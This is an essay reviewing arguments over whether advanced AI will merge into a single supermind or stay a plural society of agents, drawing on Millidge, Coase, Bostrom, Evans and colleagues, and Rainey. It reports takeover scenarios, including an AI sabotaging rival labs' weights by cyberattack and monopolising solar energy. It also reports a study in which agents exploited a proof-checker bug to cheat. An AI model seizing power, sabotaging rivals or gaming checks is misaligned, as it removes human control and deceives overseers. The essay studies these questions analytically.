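With a hundred sites and an α of 0.2, this condition requires coordination to multiply the value of effort by more than 12 if headquarters can follow ten sites, but only by more than 1.2 if it can follow all hundred. AI raises *K* and turns what local managers know into data that headquarters can own. An early example is Mrs. Fields Cookies, which in the 1980s used software at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to bake. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect some decisions to stay local even in an economy run entirely by AI, partly because machines, like people, can't write contracts that cover every contingency.

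Millidge also suggests that the difference between buying and coordinating disappears as the costs of both approach zero. One firm might absorb the whole economy, or millions of specialised firms might deal with each other so smoothly that they behave like one. He thinks either would be an economic superorganism.

The two results are quite different for the question of a singleton. The head office of a single firm can close a division that opposes it, while an economy of many firms may have nobody with that power, however well the firms coordinate. In a passage about coordination by prices, Coase wrote that society becomes "not an organization but an organism". Such an organism can work very well with nobody in charge.

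### Selection on policies

In September, Millidge approached the question through selection. He defines an agent as a policy, which is a rule that maps situations to actions. Let *S*(π) be how well policy π does under selection. After selection, the probability of finding that policy is

*p*(π) = e^(β*S*(π)) / *Z*,

where β is the strength of selection and *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose there are three policies, with scores of 1, 0.9 and 0.5:

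| β | Policy A (*S* = 1) | Policy B (*S* = 0.9) | Policy C (*S* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 39.8% | 36.0% | 24.2% |
| 10 | 72.7% | 26.8% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 99.3% | 0.7% | almost 0 |

Even the poor policy C remains common when selection is weak, but strong selection almost eliminates B, which is only slightly worse than A. As β goes to infinity, only the best policy remains.

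Some variety can survive even then. If a fourth policy scored exactly as well as A, the two would end up with half each. Policies can also differ in ways that don't affect selection, like the names of variables in code. And if selection permits a small loss ε, the room for variation in a given direction grows roughly as √(ε/κ), where κ measures how sharply performance falls off in that direction. A direction with a κ a hundred times smaller has ten times as much room.

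This model produces a population of agents who all follow the same policy, not a single agent. A thousand rival owners could all run policy A and still fight each other for energy. Bostrom's example of selfish Bob and his selfish copy is a case of this kind. Millidge's argument also requires the agents to merge into one, and the formula doesn't describe merging.

The model also assumes that a policy's score doesn't depend on what everyone else is doing. In nature it often does. Millidge cites frequency-dependent selection, in which a type does worse as it becomes more common, as a main reason no single species has taken over. When selection works this way, strengthening it can make a mixture of types more stable.

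### Strategy stealing and the internalization gap

Millidge thinks general intelligence might be an exception. If the more intelligent agent always did better, whatever the others did, no mixture would be stable and selection would favour more intelligence. He takes this possibility seriously because of what he calls strategy stealing, the idea that a more intelligent agent can do anything a less intelligent one can, and more. For example, people can't outswim a dolphin, but they can build a submarine.

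The term "strategy-stealing" has an older use with nearly the opposite implication. Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, imagines a world where unaligned AI controls 1% of resources and humans control the rest. He cites an argument by Jessica Taylor in which the humans split into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI. Neither the AI nor any group should then expect to end up with more influence than the others. If everyone can copy everyone else's strategy, the initial shares of power persist. Power concentrates in Millidge's version because the copying only goes one way. If the less intelligent agents could catch up quickly, or could copy the strategies that matter, his case would look more like Christiano's.

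Millidge himself doubts the assumption. Adding intelligence might eventually stop being worthwhile. Someone with an IQ of 145 isn't necessarily better at every task than someone with an IQ of 130, though he thinks AI might come closer to being better at everything, since it could create a specialist for each task. Some strategies also work only for people in a particular position. Anyone can order that Lake Ontario be renamed, but people take notice only if the president does. This last objection seems the most important for singletons. Control over territory, chip factories or power stations is a position of this kind, and a weaker AI would use it to resist a stronger one.

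If strategy stealing does work, the winner still wouldn't fill the world with copies of one generalist. It would create specialists for every niche, as a body creates neurons and liver cells. Independent minds might have some advantage that these specialists lack, and Millidge calls that advantage the internalization gap. More exactly, the gap is the benefit of having independent minds that a supermind cannot reproduce inside itself, either by absorbing them or by simulating them. His conditions for a merger to pay come to roughly this:

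savings from integration > internalization gap + cost of merging.

If the gap is zero and merging is cheap, even small savings are enough. A large gap could keep minds separate indefinitely.

The gap might come from exploration, because independent minds try things that no central mind would have chosen. Millidge suggests that a supermind could get some of this benefit by sending out semi-independent parts to pursue their own ideas and reabsorbing them later. He calls this a "pseudo-federalist" supermind.

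How well that would work depends on whether the independence has to be real. A company's outside auditor is useful partly because the company can't edit the audit. A supermind could create an auditor, but if it can rewrite the auditor whenever they disagree, the auditor isn't much of a check on its mistakes. If it can't, one of its parts is outside its control. Easier communication wouldn't solve this problem.

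### Who can rewrite whom

Millidge thinks individuality could exist at three levels in such a system. The supermind, at the top, is a principal that controls resources and has its own values. Policies are subminds within it that behave in a recognisable way over time and may have budgets and some freedom of action. Capabilities, at the lowest level, are modules that subminds load and use, and they may still carry traces of whoever made them.

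He measures these traces by how much of a thing you couldn't have predicted from its function and surroundings. If Einstein hadn't discovered relativity, somebody else would have within a decade or two, so the theory contains little that is specifically his. Dolly Parton's songs contain more that is specifically hers, because nobody else would have written quite the same ones.

A submind could have plenty of individuality in this sense and still have no power. Suppose a supermind splits off a copy, lets it specialise in chemistry for a month, then merges what it has learned back in. The copy may have developed its own habits, but the supermind could have changed any of them at any moment. Millidge therefore adds a stricter test, which he calls sovereignty. A part is sovereign over a feature of itself if the whole cannot change that feature. Humans largely pass this test today because nobody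 has the technology to rewrite a brain. Current language models fail it because people can change their weights and the text they are given.

On this test, the parts of a supermind are not sovereign if it could interfere with them, even if it never does. Sovereignty can also be partial, and control over its own values is not enough for a part to resist the whole. A submind whose values nobody else can alter might still depend on the supermind for electricity, which would make it hard to persuade but easy to switch off.

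A singleton in Bostrom's sense doesn't need the power to rewrite minds. A world government, for example, could prevent any threat to its rule without being able to edit its citizens' thoughts. A supermind that controlled its parts as completely as Millidge imagines would therefore have far more power over them than Bostrom's definition requires.

Millidge doesn't think technology will protect sovereignty in the long run. He expects sovereignty to survive only if independence has lasting benefits, if selection is weak enough to tolerate some inefficiency, or if people build AI systems that value individuality and are able to keep doing so. He favours the last option, and proposes a rule against rewriting minds, with exceptions for those who attack others. He notes that a part regaining its sovereignty would look like cancer to the supermind.

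### How large a mind could be

Distance limits how closely the parts of a mind can work together, because no signal travels faster than light. In a spherical mind of radius *R*, a message takes 2*R*/*c* to cross the sphere, where *c* is the speed of light, and an answer arrives after 4*R*/*c*. Millidge assumes that a mind could take minutes to hours to coordinate, and concludes that it could have a radius of 1 to 10 astronomical units (AU). One AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun, which light covers in about 8.3 minutes.

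The table below shows this for several sizes. The last column gives the number of tokens, or fragments of words, that an AI producing 1,000 a second would generate while waiting for an answer. Millidge put the maximum speed of models in January 2026 at a few thousand tokens a second.

| Distance | One way | There and back | Tokens while waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across a 1 km data centre | 3.3 microseconds | 6.7 microseconds | less than one |
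| Through the Earth | 0.04 seconds | 0.085 seconds | 85 |
| Across a sphere of radius 1 AU | 17 minutes | 33 minutes | 2 million |
| Across a sphere of radius 10 AU | 2.8 hours | 5.5 hours | 20 million |
| From the Sun to Alpha Centauri | 4.4 years | 8.7 years | about 280 billion |

Millidge's range is consistent with these figures. Light could cross the Earth and return about twelve times a second, so his estimate for a smaller, Earth-sized mind, which he said in his December talk would take seconds to think a thought, is too pessimistic. Processing would add to the delay, so his conclusion that such a mind might think at roughly human speed is still plausible.

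Two million tokens would fill about fifteen novels. An AI on one side of a mind with a radius of 1 AU would have thought that much before it heard back from the other side, so it would have to make urgent decisions alone. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give the example of Mars landers, which have to act autonomously because signals from Earth take so long. (They describe delays of 4.3 to 21 minutes as round trips, but given the distance to Mars these must be roughly the one-way times.)

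The centre can still control a part that has to act alone for half an hour, because it can rewrite the part later or design it in advance to decide as the centre would. Millidge points out that some human empires in the age of sail held together even though messages took months or up to a year. The limit of 1 to 10 AU therefore applies to thinking together, and a supermind could probably rule a much larger region. He believes that the whole solar system would be well within its reach, but in July he expected each of the other stars to have its own self-sufficient supermind. If a supermind could align its colonies perfectly, though, they might share its values forever even without any contact.

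### Which premises matter most

Millidge makes five assumptions in his July post. First, the world does not start with a singleton or a few agents that have absorbed everything. Second, it contains many AIs that can exchange parts of their minds. Third, computing power, storage and especially bandwidth increase enormously. Fourth, AI minds have no hard boundaries, so they can merge and often do. Fifth, some individuality remains, so the minds have not already all merged into one.

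The first assumption draws on Millidge's earlier argument, in *BCIs and the ecosystem of modular minds* (a BCI is a brain–computer interface), that AI was taking off slowly, without one system suddenly improving itself far beyond the rest. The fourth assumption matters most, because if minds can merge easily and often do, larger minds are an unsurprising result. It is harder to explain why an independent AI would agree to merge, since it might not be able to back out afterwards.

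Millidge argues in his talk that an AI would join a supermind only if it found the supermind's values acceptable, so a supermind that grew by attracting members would have to combine their values in some way. He thinks this makes the supermind less likely to end up with an arbitrary goal like making paperclips. But by the same reasoning, an AI that refuses to join would have some bargaining power. It could ask to keep its own hardware or a right to leave, and a supermind whose members had such rights would be a loose hierarchy. Millidge also mentions slime moulds, whose cells gather to reproduce and then disperse. AIs might likewise merge for one project and separate afterwards.

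In July, Millidge considered whether AIs might want to stay independent. He doubts this would last, because selection would work against it and because AIs might find ways to combine their goals and prove cryptographically that they had done so. The proof would help AIs trust each other when they merge, but it might not protect a member from being outvoted or rewritten later if the merged mind could change its own rules.

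Rival AIs might also stay separate because each type has weaknesses that the others can exploit. Millidge doubts this too, since a mind with the computing power of an entire star seems unlikely to have obvious weaknesses. But he admits that this may be a failure of imagination, because humans have systematic weaknesses even though our abilities would have been unimaginable to the first worms.

Millidge's best empirical evidence is that large general systems have become more dominant as AI has improved. A few years ago he predicted that specialised systems would become increasingly important, but he now thinks events have "pretty convincingly falsified" this. He argues that if the trend continues, there will be few intrinsic barriers to a singleton. The trend supports the idea that one kind of mind can fill many niches. It is weaker evidence that one agent will control them, because it has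 occurred while, by Millidge's own account, many labs remain closely matched.

### The January case for several powers

Millidge (2026) makes the opposite argument in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, and that competition is central to it. He asks how the first AGI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to defeat all its rivals. The usual answer is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI makes itself better at AI research and so improves faster and faster. He argues that this works only if the time the AI needs to double its capability is much shorter than its lead over its closest rival.

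The advantage a lead gives depends on how quickly capability doubles. If a leader is *L* months ahead of its rival and both double in capability every *T* months, the leader is always 2^(*L*/*T*) times as capable. A six-month lead makes it twice as capable if the doubling time is six months, and 64 times as capable if the doubling time is one month. Millidge noted in January that training a successor commonly took three to six months, which allows few rounds of improvement in a close race. He also thought that the returns to self-improvement were probably diminishing, and that chips and electricity would take months or years to obtain however clever the AI was.

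But some parts of an AI system, such as the software around the model, can improve without a full training run, and an AI might learn new skills while it works, as people do. It might also sabotage rivals directly. Millidge considers a cyberattack the fastest method, since an AI that got into a rival lab's computers could delete or quietly corrupt the rival's weights.

A leader might not need a decisive moment, because if more resources bring faster growth, a small lead could gradually become a very large one. Human empires tend to run into internal conflict as they grow, but AGIs might mostly avoid it. Millidge still expected rivals to survive, based on strategy games such as *Civilization*. When one player starts to pull ahead, the others join forces, and the leader can't beat all of them together even if it could beat each of them alone. If strength adds up, a leader twice as strong as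 each of its rivals is weaker than any three of them, but it would take at least 65 rivals to outweigh a leader 64 times as strong. Millidge concluded that without a decisive advantage, a singleton was very unlikely in the medium term and a somewhat stable oligopoly of AGIs was the most likely result.

The comparison with games has limits, some of which he mentions. In a game, players can communicate instantly and usually care only about winning, and normally no deal would benefit everyone. In reality, the leader could offer one member of the coalition a share of the gains, which might break up the coalition.

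Millidge's January argument is mostly about conquest, while his later ones are mostly about merging. A coalition strong enough to stop a conqueror does nothing to stop its own members from merging. In a footnote, Millidge already suggested that AGIs might escape a stalemate by agreeing to divide the universe in proportion to their power. Such a deal could keep them apart permanently or lead to closer integration.

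The two arguments are connected, though. In September, Millidge accepted that if there were enough different agents at the start, they might form a coalition against any potential winner, and that strong selection would then stabilise the balance between them. So the oligopoly he expected in January could prevent the collapse into one mind he described in September. Which of the two happens may depend on whether AIs learn to merge before or after they have divided up the world's chips, energy and territory.

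### More than one supermind

In a footnote to the September post, Millidge says that "supermind" is a better term than "singleton", because there could be several competing or cooperating superminds, each containing a huge number of subminds. He compares today's groups of AI agents to the slime moulds of this future world.

This is a large concession, because the argument from Coase explains why minds might become very big but doesn't imply that there will be only one. A supermind stops growing when adding another part uses more resources than it brings in, and at that size there might be room for several, perhaps five. Strategy stealing could leave only one, but only if that one were sufficiently more intelligent for long enough and the others' territory and hardware didn't protect them. If two superminds had separate power supplies and weapons, and neither could disarm or rewrite the other,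 the world would be multipolar even if each had complete control over its own parts.

One AI might also become dominant without any merger. Millidge's January post includes a scenario in which one AI gains control of most of the Sun's energy and uses it to stop its rivals from sending out probes. The rivals survive on Earth, but the leader gets most of the reachable universe because, Millidge thinks, defenders in space usually have the advantage and settled regions are very hard to take. The leader would have to maintain the ban for at least thousands of years, and possibly millions, until its colonies were secure.

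In his talk, Millidge suggested that the world might eventually become a singleton, because it can enter that state but not leave it. This depends on nothing inside the singleton ever breaking away, but the same talk describes two ways a part could break away. A submind could start reproducing for its own benefit, which he calls mind cancer, or a colony light-years away could slowly develop different values.

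## The argument that evolution points to a society of minds

Millidge takes the history of cells and bodies as a sign that AI minds will merge. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) draw the opposite conclusion from the same history in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, a short essay published in *Science* in March. All three belong to Google's Paradigms of Intelligence research team. In the usual picture of the "singularity", one machine improves itself until it far surpasses everyone. They call this picture "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption". They argue that if AI follows the pattern of earlier major transitions, it will be plural, social and closely bound up with people.

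### Earlier "intelligence explosions"

According to this argument, each earlier jump in intelligence came more from a new social unit of thinking than from better individual brains. Primate intelligence grew with the size of the social group. Language let knowledge accumulate over generations. Writing, law and bureaucracy then moved some of this intelligence into institutions that can plan further ahead than any of their members. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand the accounts' role in the economy, so the accounting system was in a sense more intelligent than he was.

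Large language models come next in the series. They learn from text that people wrote for one another, so they contain a compressed record of human social life. Evans and his co-authors conclude that the way to make AI more powerful is to build richer societies of people and AI systems, with intelligence "growing like a city". They expect eight billion people to interact with hundreds of billions of agents, and eventually trillions. One person might direct many agents, one AI might serve many people, and mixed teams might form and dissolve several times a day.

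These agents could also divide. An agent with a difficult task could start copies of itself, give each copy a subtask and combine their results. A copy that got stuck could start its own smaller group, which would disappear after solving the problem.

This is very close to Millidge's supermind, which splits off copies and reabsorbs them. In both cases the original agent creates and ends the others and sets their tasks, so it has a great deal of control over them. The arrangement looks more like a society when the agents belong to different owners.

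### Two kinds of precedent

The essay draws on Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's major transitions, which include both language and the multicellular body. But people who learned to speak or write could still leave one group and join another, while the ancestors of our mitochondria and skin cells lost the ability to live on their own.

Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues draw this contrast explicitly in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024). They think language arguably counts as a major transition, but it hasn't yet produced separate superorganisms because people move freely between overlapping groups. Where a transition did produce a superorganism, the parts usually became simpler and more dependent. Specialised insect castes, for instance, have smaller brains. An intelligent part may be more useful to the whole, but it is also harder to control, and what it invents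 may threaten the whole, as cancer does. However, simplifying the parts probably limits how much the collective can discover, which is a point in favour of the looser society that Evans and his co-authors expect.

Not all of their examples favour plurality. Writing, law and bureaucracy also helped rulers hold large states together, and Bostrom treats the growth from bands to states as evidence that a singleton will form. Yohay Carmel goes further in *Human societal development* (2023), where he asks whether human society is becoming a new individual. He traces six steps, from the first farming settlements to today's global network, and predicts that societies will control their members more and more.

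In *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, Nejad Kourki (2025) replies that societies hardly ever reproduce. A state that conquers its neighbours has grown, but it has no offspring. Complex adaptations evolve through selection among many offspring, so selection can't easily turn a society into an individual. He also doubts that complexity always reduces freedom, citing David Graeber and David Wengrow, who argue that some of the earliest cities, in Mesopotamia, the Indus Valley and Ukraine, managed without much control from the top.

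Nejad Kourki also quotes four reasons that Daniel McShea gives for doubting that societies are individuals. The reasons are about people, and AI agents may differ on each of them:

| | Human societies, according to McShea | Groups of AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | People have ties that cut across groups, which weakens any strict hierarchy | Copies started by one agent form a strict hierarchy, but agents trading in an open market don't |
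| Reproduction | Societies mostly persist or grow, and rarely produce daughter societies | An operator can copy a whole team at once |
| Specialisation | Mostly a matter of behaviour, and mostly reversible | Easy to reverse if it comes from instructions, harder for the agent itself to reverse if it comes from training |
| Simpler parts | Little evidence that people have become simpler | A developer can replace a general model with a small one that does a single job |

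Reproduction is probably the most important difference, and an experiment with bacteria shows why. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes 60 small communities that each began with equal numbers of red and green bacteria. Every 48 hours, the experimenters picked the 30 communities closest to an even mix, used each to start two new ones and discarded the rest. After 35 rounds, mixed communities remained. In a control experiment where the experimenters picked communities at random, the faster-growing green bacteria had taken over completely.

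The bacteria could not reproduce as a pair, so the experimenters gave them a way to do it. Rainey calls this ecological scaffolding. He predicts that if such selection continued, the bacteria would evolve their own ways to keep the mixture stable. He thinks people and AI devices could become a joint unit in a similar way, if children received devices that carried their parents' algorithms.

If a company copied its most successful teams of agents and shut down the others, selection would act on whole teams, and an agent that sacrificed itself for its team could be copied along with the rest. Language and writing would then be poor precedents for AI, because nobody ever copied a whole society. They would be better precedents if agents moved freely between teams and owners kept or replaced them one at a time. So the history of life doesn't settle whether AI will consist of many minds, which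 depends in large part on whether people copy individual agents or whole collectives.

### Debate inside one model

The essay's main evidence from present AI is *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), a study that two of its authors helped write. Kim, Lai and colleagues examined reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They argue that these chains of thought work like a conversation between people with different personalities and expertise, which they call a society of thought.

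Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and four ordinary models answered 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects. Another AI model counted how often each text contained a question followed by its answer, a change of perspective, a conflict between perspectives or a reconciliation of them. After adjustment for length, DeepSeek-R1's texts were about 35 percentage points more likely than those of its ordinary counterpart to contain a question and answer, and 21 points more likely to contain a change of perspective. For QwQ-32B the differences were 46 and 38 points.

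The judging model also estimated how many voices each text contained. It counted five in one chemistry solution, including a sceptic who kept checking assumptions. Kim and colleagues tested the judge on 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed, and its estimates correlated at 0.86 with the real number of speakers. This shows that the judge can count speakers when there are several, but it is weaker evidence that a model's chain of thought contains several voices.

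Kim and colleagues tested whether conversation improves reasoning in a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They found a pattern of activity that appears with expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", and strengthened it while the model solved arithmetic puzzles. One puzzle is to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, and a solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Accuracy on 1,024 puzzles rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. Suppressing the pattern instead lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

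That is a large effect, but extra conversation may not be the whole cause. The change also made the model check its work about six more times per puzzle. Wrong attempts are easy to spot in these puzzles, so a model that keeps checking and retrying should do better whether or not it does so in several voices. Using a statistical analysis, Kim and colleagues attribute only about a fifth of the gain to checking and similar habits. But that estimate depends on assumptions about what causes what, and a puzzle that rewards trial and error is a favourable test.

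They also trained a small model with rewards only for correct answers in the right format. Over 250 training steps, its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%. Its text also came to include more self-questioning and internal disagreement, although it got no reward for either. By step 120 the text contained two recognisable voices that used the word "we". But reconciliation hardly increased, and changes of perspective became rarer after about step 160.

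In another experiment, Kim and colleagues first trained models on either dialogues or monologues about the same problems. By step 40 of later training, one model had reached 38% accuracy after dialogues and 28% after monologues. For a second model, the figures at step 150 were 40% and 18%. The advantage over no preparation may be temporary, because a version of the first model trained on neither kind of text eventually caught up with the dialogue-trained version. They acknowledge that the models were small and the tasks simple.

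Evans and his co-authors emphasise that nobody trained the models to hold internal debates. But the models' earlier training data included an enormous amount of human conversation, and the rewards may simply have strengthened a pattern learned from it. The experiments therefore don't show that good reasoning has to be social.

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026), a later study of 15,282 solutions by 15 small models, suggests that much of the benefit comes from catching mistakes. Reasoning models were much more likely to correct themselves, consider alternatives and express doubt. Yet in the text-only models, solutions that considered alternatives were right only 1 percentage point more often than the others, and those that expressed doubt were right 14 points less often. One of the best signs of a correct answer was confidence that matched the strength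 of the reasoning, but the AI judge that rated the solutions had seen the correct answers, which may have influenced its ratings.

When Nyandwi and colleagues compared a reasoning model's attempts at the same mathematics problem, those that included self-correction were correct about 27 percentage points more often. Reasoning models also reached the right answer in 41% of the mathematics solutions in which the judge had found a flaw, compared with 18% for ordinary models. These are only correlations, but they suggest that arguing with itself helps a model mainly when it has made a mistake.

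Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the voices are a simulated group or one mind imagining a group. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, leans toward the second view in his newsletter Import AI (2026). He thinks a model has to represent other perspectives, and even other minds, to solve hard problems.

The choice matters less for the question of who holds power. The voices share the same weights, and the same reward trains all of them. None has its own hardware or can refuse to go along with the final answer. Someone who argues with herself before deciding is still one decision-maker, and a singleton could do the same. Internal debate might even make it more capable. The study is therefore evidence that several perspectives can improve reasoning, but it provides little evidence about whether power will be divided among separate agents.

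### Collectives of separate agents

Separate agents could give a society more real independence. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) treat collectives of agents as one of four routes from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, alongside larger models, new kinds of algorithm, and AI that improves itself. To count as superintelligence, they say, AI would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem.

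Genewein and colleagues don't assume any particular structure for such a collective. The agents might trade in a market, where prices would coordinate them with nobody in charge, or they might be copies of one agent under central direction. Human organisations need many layers of management because people communicate slowly, but an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee. In the extreme case, Genewein and colleagues imagine something like the Borg, the collective mind in *Star Trek*. They also describe group agents, such as fully automated companies, whose beliefs and goals differ from those of their members. They expect different structures to suit different situations, and think that people can influence which ones arise.

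So superintelligence could come from a society of agents and still have a single centre. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) warns that several simple AI systems could unintentionally form a "super-agent" with goals that none of them has individually.

Genewein and colleagues also point out that specialisation in today's collectives is often superficial. The agents are frequently the same general model with different instructions, and the group gains mostly from working in parallel. Whether such similar agents can benefit from diversity as human teams do is still an open question.

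Petter Holme, who studies networks, doubts that collectives will be so intelligent. He calls Evans and his colleagues his greatest role models, but his blog post *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* argues that groups can also make their members more stupid. One of his examples is the diminishing return on investment in academic science. If collective intelligence and collective stupidity now roughly cancel out, AI agents that learn from human knowledge may not get much further than we have. Holme doesn't claim to know whether this is so, and suggests finding out before going ahead.

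AI's recent results in mathematics make an early limit of this kind look unlikely. Genewein and colleagues mention one such result, a computer-checkable proof that AI proposed for the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns quantum speed-ups. But Holme is right that groups of models can go wrong together. *When Models Choose the Question* (2026) cites research in which such groups developed shared biases, and other work linking dense communication to settling on scientific ideas too early.

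Groups of models also differ from groups of people in when they disagree. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) had models re-enact real discussions. On a logic puzzle with a correct answer, the models converged more than the people had. In a classroom discussion about using AI in hiring, which had no correct answer, they converged less and held on to their opinions more. The classroom comparison covered five groups with 20 people in total, so its result is only suggestive.

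Holme also thinks we should stop arguing from analogies with human society, because AI agents don't have to remain models of people. Developers who optimise them for profit may soon make them into something quite different. If he is right, the history of language is a poor guide to AI and the history of cells may be no better, which would weaken the case for a supermind as well as the case for a society. The analogies can still suggest what to look for, such as whether operators copy whole teams.

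### Institutions that check one another

Evans and his co-authors also propose a way to govern such a society. Developers now train models largely on human feedback, which they compare to a parent correcting a child. They argue that this can't work for billions of agents, which will need institutions with clear roles and rules. A court works because everyone knows what a judge, a lawyer and a jury are supposed to do, whoever fills those roles.

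AI systems would fill some of these roles and check one another. A labour ministry's AI might examine a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, and a court's AI might review the risk assessments that the executive branch's AI produces. The essay compares this to the separation of powers in the US constitution and argues that no intelligence, human or artificial, should regulate itself.

For this to work, the checkers need the power to act on what they find. Genewein and colleagues describe a group of agents that had to prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Other agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott, but they could not punish the cheats. The researchers who ran the study think that the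 power to punish, or a way to call in the experimenters, could have stopped the cheating.

If AI institutions did have effective powers of this kind over the whole world, they could prevent arms races and solve other global coordination problems. The society would then be a singleton on the weaker reading of Bostrom's definition, despite its diversity. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain a variety of societies within itself, as protection against its own mistakes. The plural world that Evans and his co-authors hope for could therefore also be a singleton.

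On the demanding reading, the institutions would also have to be able to defeat any challenger, including a coalition of the most powerful AIs or a rebellion by one of the enforcers. Institutions with separated powers could still be this strong. The branches of the US government check one another, but together they can overrule any company. If the AI institutions lacked that strength, the most powerful agents would obey the rules only as long as it suited them, and the society would be a loose hierarchy.

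The essay's examples of AI checks all operate within a single country. An American auditor has no authority over a Chinese laboratory, so these checks alone would produce a multipolar world of well-regulated states. A global singleton would also need an institution above the states.

Evans and his co-authors worry that fear of a single giant mind will lead to policies against a technology that may never exist. They may be right about the technology, but some of those policies could still be useful, because someone who captured a worldwide system of enforcement could rule a society of billions of separate minds without merging any of them.

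## The argument that unity and supremacy are separate properties

Comparing AI collectives with biological individuals may conflate unity with supremacy. Unity, in the evolutionary sense, concerns reproduction and selection, while supremacy concerns control and the absence of rivals. A honeybee colony is about as unified as a group of animals can be, but it has no power over the colony in the next tree. Someone who ruled the world through enforcement alone would have supremacy without unity. If these properties are separate, even a perfect argument that AI systems will combine as cells did would not settle whether they will form a singleton.

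This argument combines definitions from biologists and philosophers who did not make it themselves or draw its consequences for AI. Godfrey-Smith and Rainey analyse individuality but don't discuss singletons, and Bostrom defines a singleton without mentioning reproduction.

### What counts as a Darwinian individual

Godfrey-Smith calls anything that takes part in evolution by natural selection a Darwinian individual. To decide whether something qualifies, he asks whether things of that kind vary, pass on traits when they reproduce, and differ in how successfully they reproduce. He applies this test to genes, cells, animals, groups and even ideas.

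He distinguishes this category from organisms, which are close to what Wilson and Barker call physiological individuals. An organism in this sense is a system that maintains itself, and it could last indefinitely without reproducing.

Most familiar animals seem to be both organisms and Darwinian individuals, but something can be one without being the other. A gene is a Darwinian individual but clearly not an organism, because it relies on a cell to copy it. A person together with her gut bacteria may be an organism without being a Darwinian individual. The bacteria help keep her alive, but she picked up many of them from her surroundings rather than from her parents. She and the bacteria belong to separate lines of descent, which come together again in each generation.

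In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) uses the same idea to ask when people and AI might become one individual. His test is whether the parts share a reproductive fate, meaning that the combination reproduces as a unit. The parts can start as separate lineages, but a lineage can also produce something new from within itself and later make it part of what it passes on, which Rainey calls an autogenic transition. AI could be such a case because people made it.

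Rainey considers three ways this might happen. AI systems might copy themselves, evolve in their own right and form partnerships with people, as the ancestors of mitochondria did with larger cells. Parents might pass AI systems on to their children, as in his earlier proposal. Or central AI systems might coordinate human affairs and improve through retraining, but never reproduce. Rainey thinks that copying or inheritance could produce a new individual. A central system, whose way of lasting he calls "persistence without descent", could not do so without some further arrangement, because only people would be reproducing.

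Rainey thus largely excludes from Darwinian individuality the kind of AI that looks most like a singleton, a powerful central system that regulates human affairs. He allows a borderline case in which institutions let people reproduce only in conjunction with a particular AI system. Selection might then begin to act on the combination. But a system able to impose that rule on everyone would have enormous power before the combination became a new individual.

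Becoming a single individual doesn't determine which part controls the new unit. Two partners formed the eukaryotic cell. One gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, while the other became the mitochondrion, lost most of its genes and came under the control of the nucleus. Rainey warns that people could end up in the mitochondrion's position, and that having created AI would not protect them.

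### Four combinations

Two properties that can each be present or absent give four possible cases:

| | Supreme in its domain | Not supreme |
|---|---|---|
| **Darwinian individual** | A world-dominating collective that reproduces | A honeybee colony |
| **Not a Darwinian individual** | A liberal world republic | Today's states |

Natural selection could make honeybee colonies cohesive only because there were many of them and some left more daughter colonies than others. Waring, Wood and Szathmáry (2024) apply this reasoning to human societies in *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene*. They think human evolution may be an unfinished transition from individuals to groups, and they write that it would produce a *population* of cultural superorganisms if it ever finished.

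This is probably the most important objection to the analogy. A transition in individuality normally ends with many new individuals competing with one another, which for AI would mean a multipolar world. A singleton would require a further step, such as conquest or a binding agreement, and the theory of transitions does not imply that this step will follow.

A liberal world republic is one of Bostrom's own examples of a singleton. Its government could put down any rebellion and collect taxes everywhere, but only its individual citizens would reproduce, not the republic itself. Waring and his co-authors make a related argument that managing the biosphere to address climate change and other global problems might require a lot of cooperation between countries, but must require less than a full transition, in which some members would give up reproduction altogether. They note that global environmental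 agreements already exist, such as the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. These agreements fall far short of a world government, but they do suggest that people can coordinate across the whole world without becoming anything like a beehive.

Today's states are not supreme, since even the strongest has rivals it can't disarm. Bostrom describes the League of Nations and the United Nations as the most ambitious attempts so far at even a limited world government. Carmel argues in *Human societal development* that states may be becoming individuals, which is a more controversial claim. He points out that an American government list now contains 5,412 occupations and that hardly anyone could leave society and survive alone.

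But in Carmel's own comparison, when cells or insects formed larger units, the first specialisation was between members that reproduce and members that don't. It appeared in groups of hundreds, yet human societies of a billion people have never developed it. Carmel answers that societies can change through their members' behaviour, without some societies outbreeding others. That may be true, but it doesn't answer Nejad Kourki's point that complex adaptations need selection among many offspring. Carmel himself suggests that any such transition is still at an embryonic stage, given how quickly states rise and collapse, so "neither" seems the right description for now.

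Companies are better candidates than states. Waring and colleagues count about 200 nations, with a generation time of roughly 250 years, and an estimated 300 million companies that last less than 20 years on average. Selection could therefore work much faster on companies. Companies mostly lack offspring, but Rainey suggests that AI could change this. If a firm's routines, knowledge and training methods were all in portable AI systems, somebody could copy them to a new place and recruit new staff, producing a daughter firm that resembled its parent.

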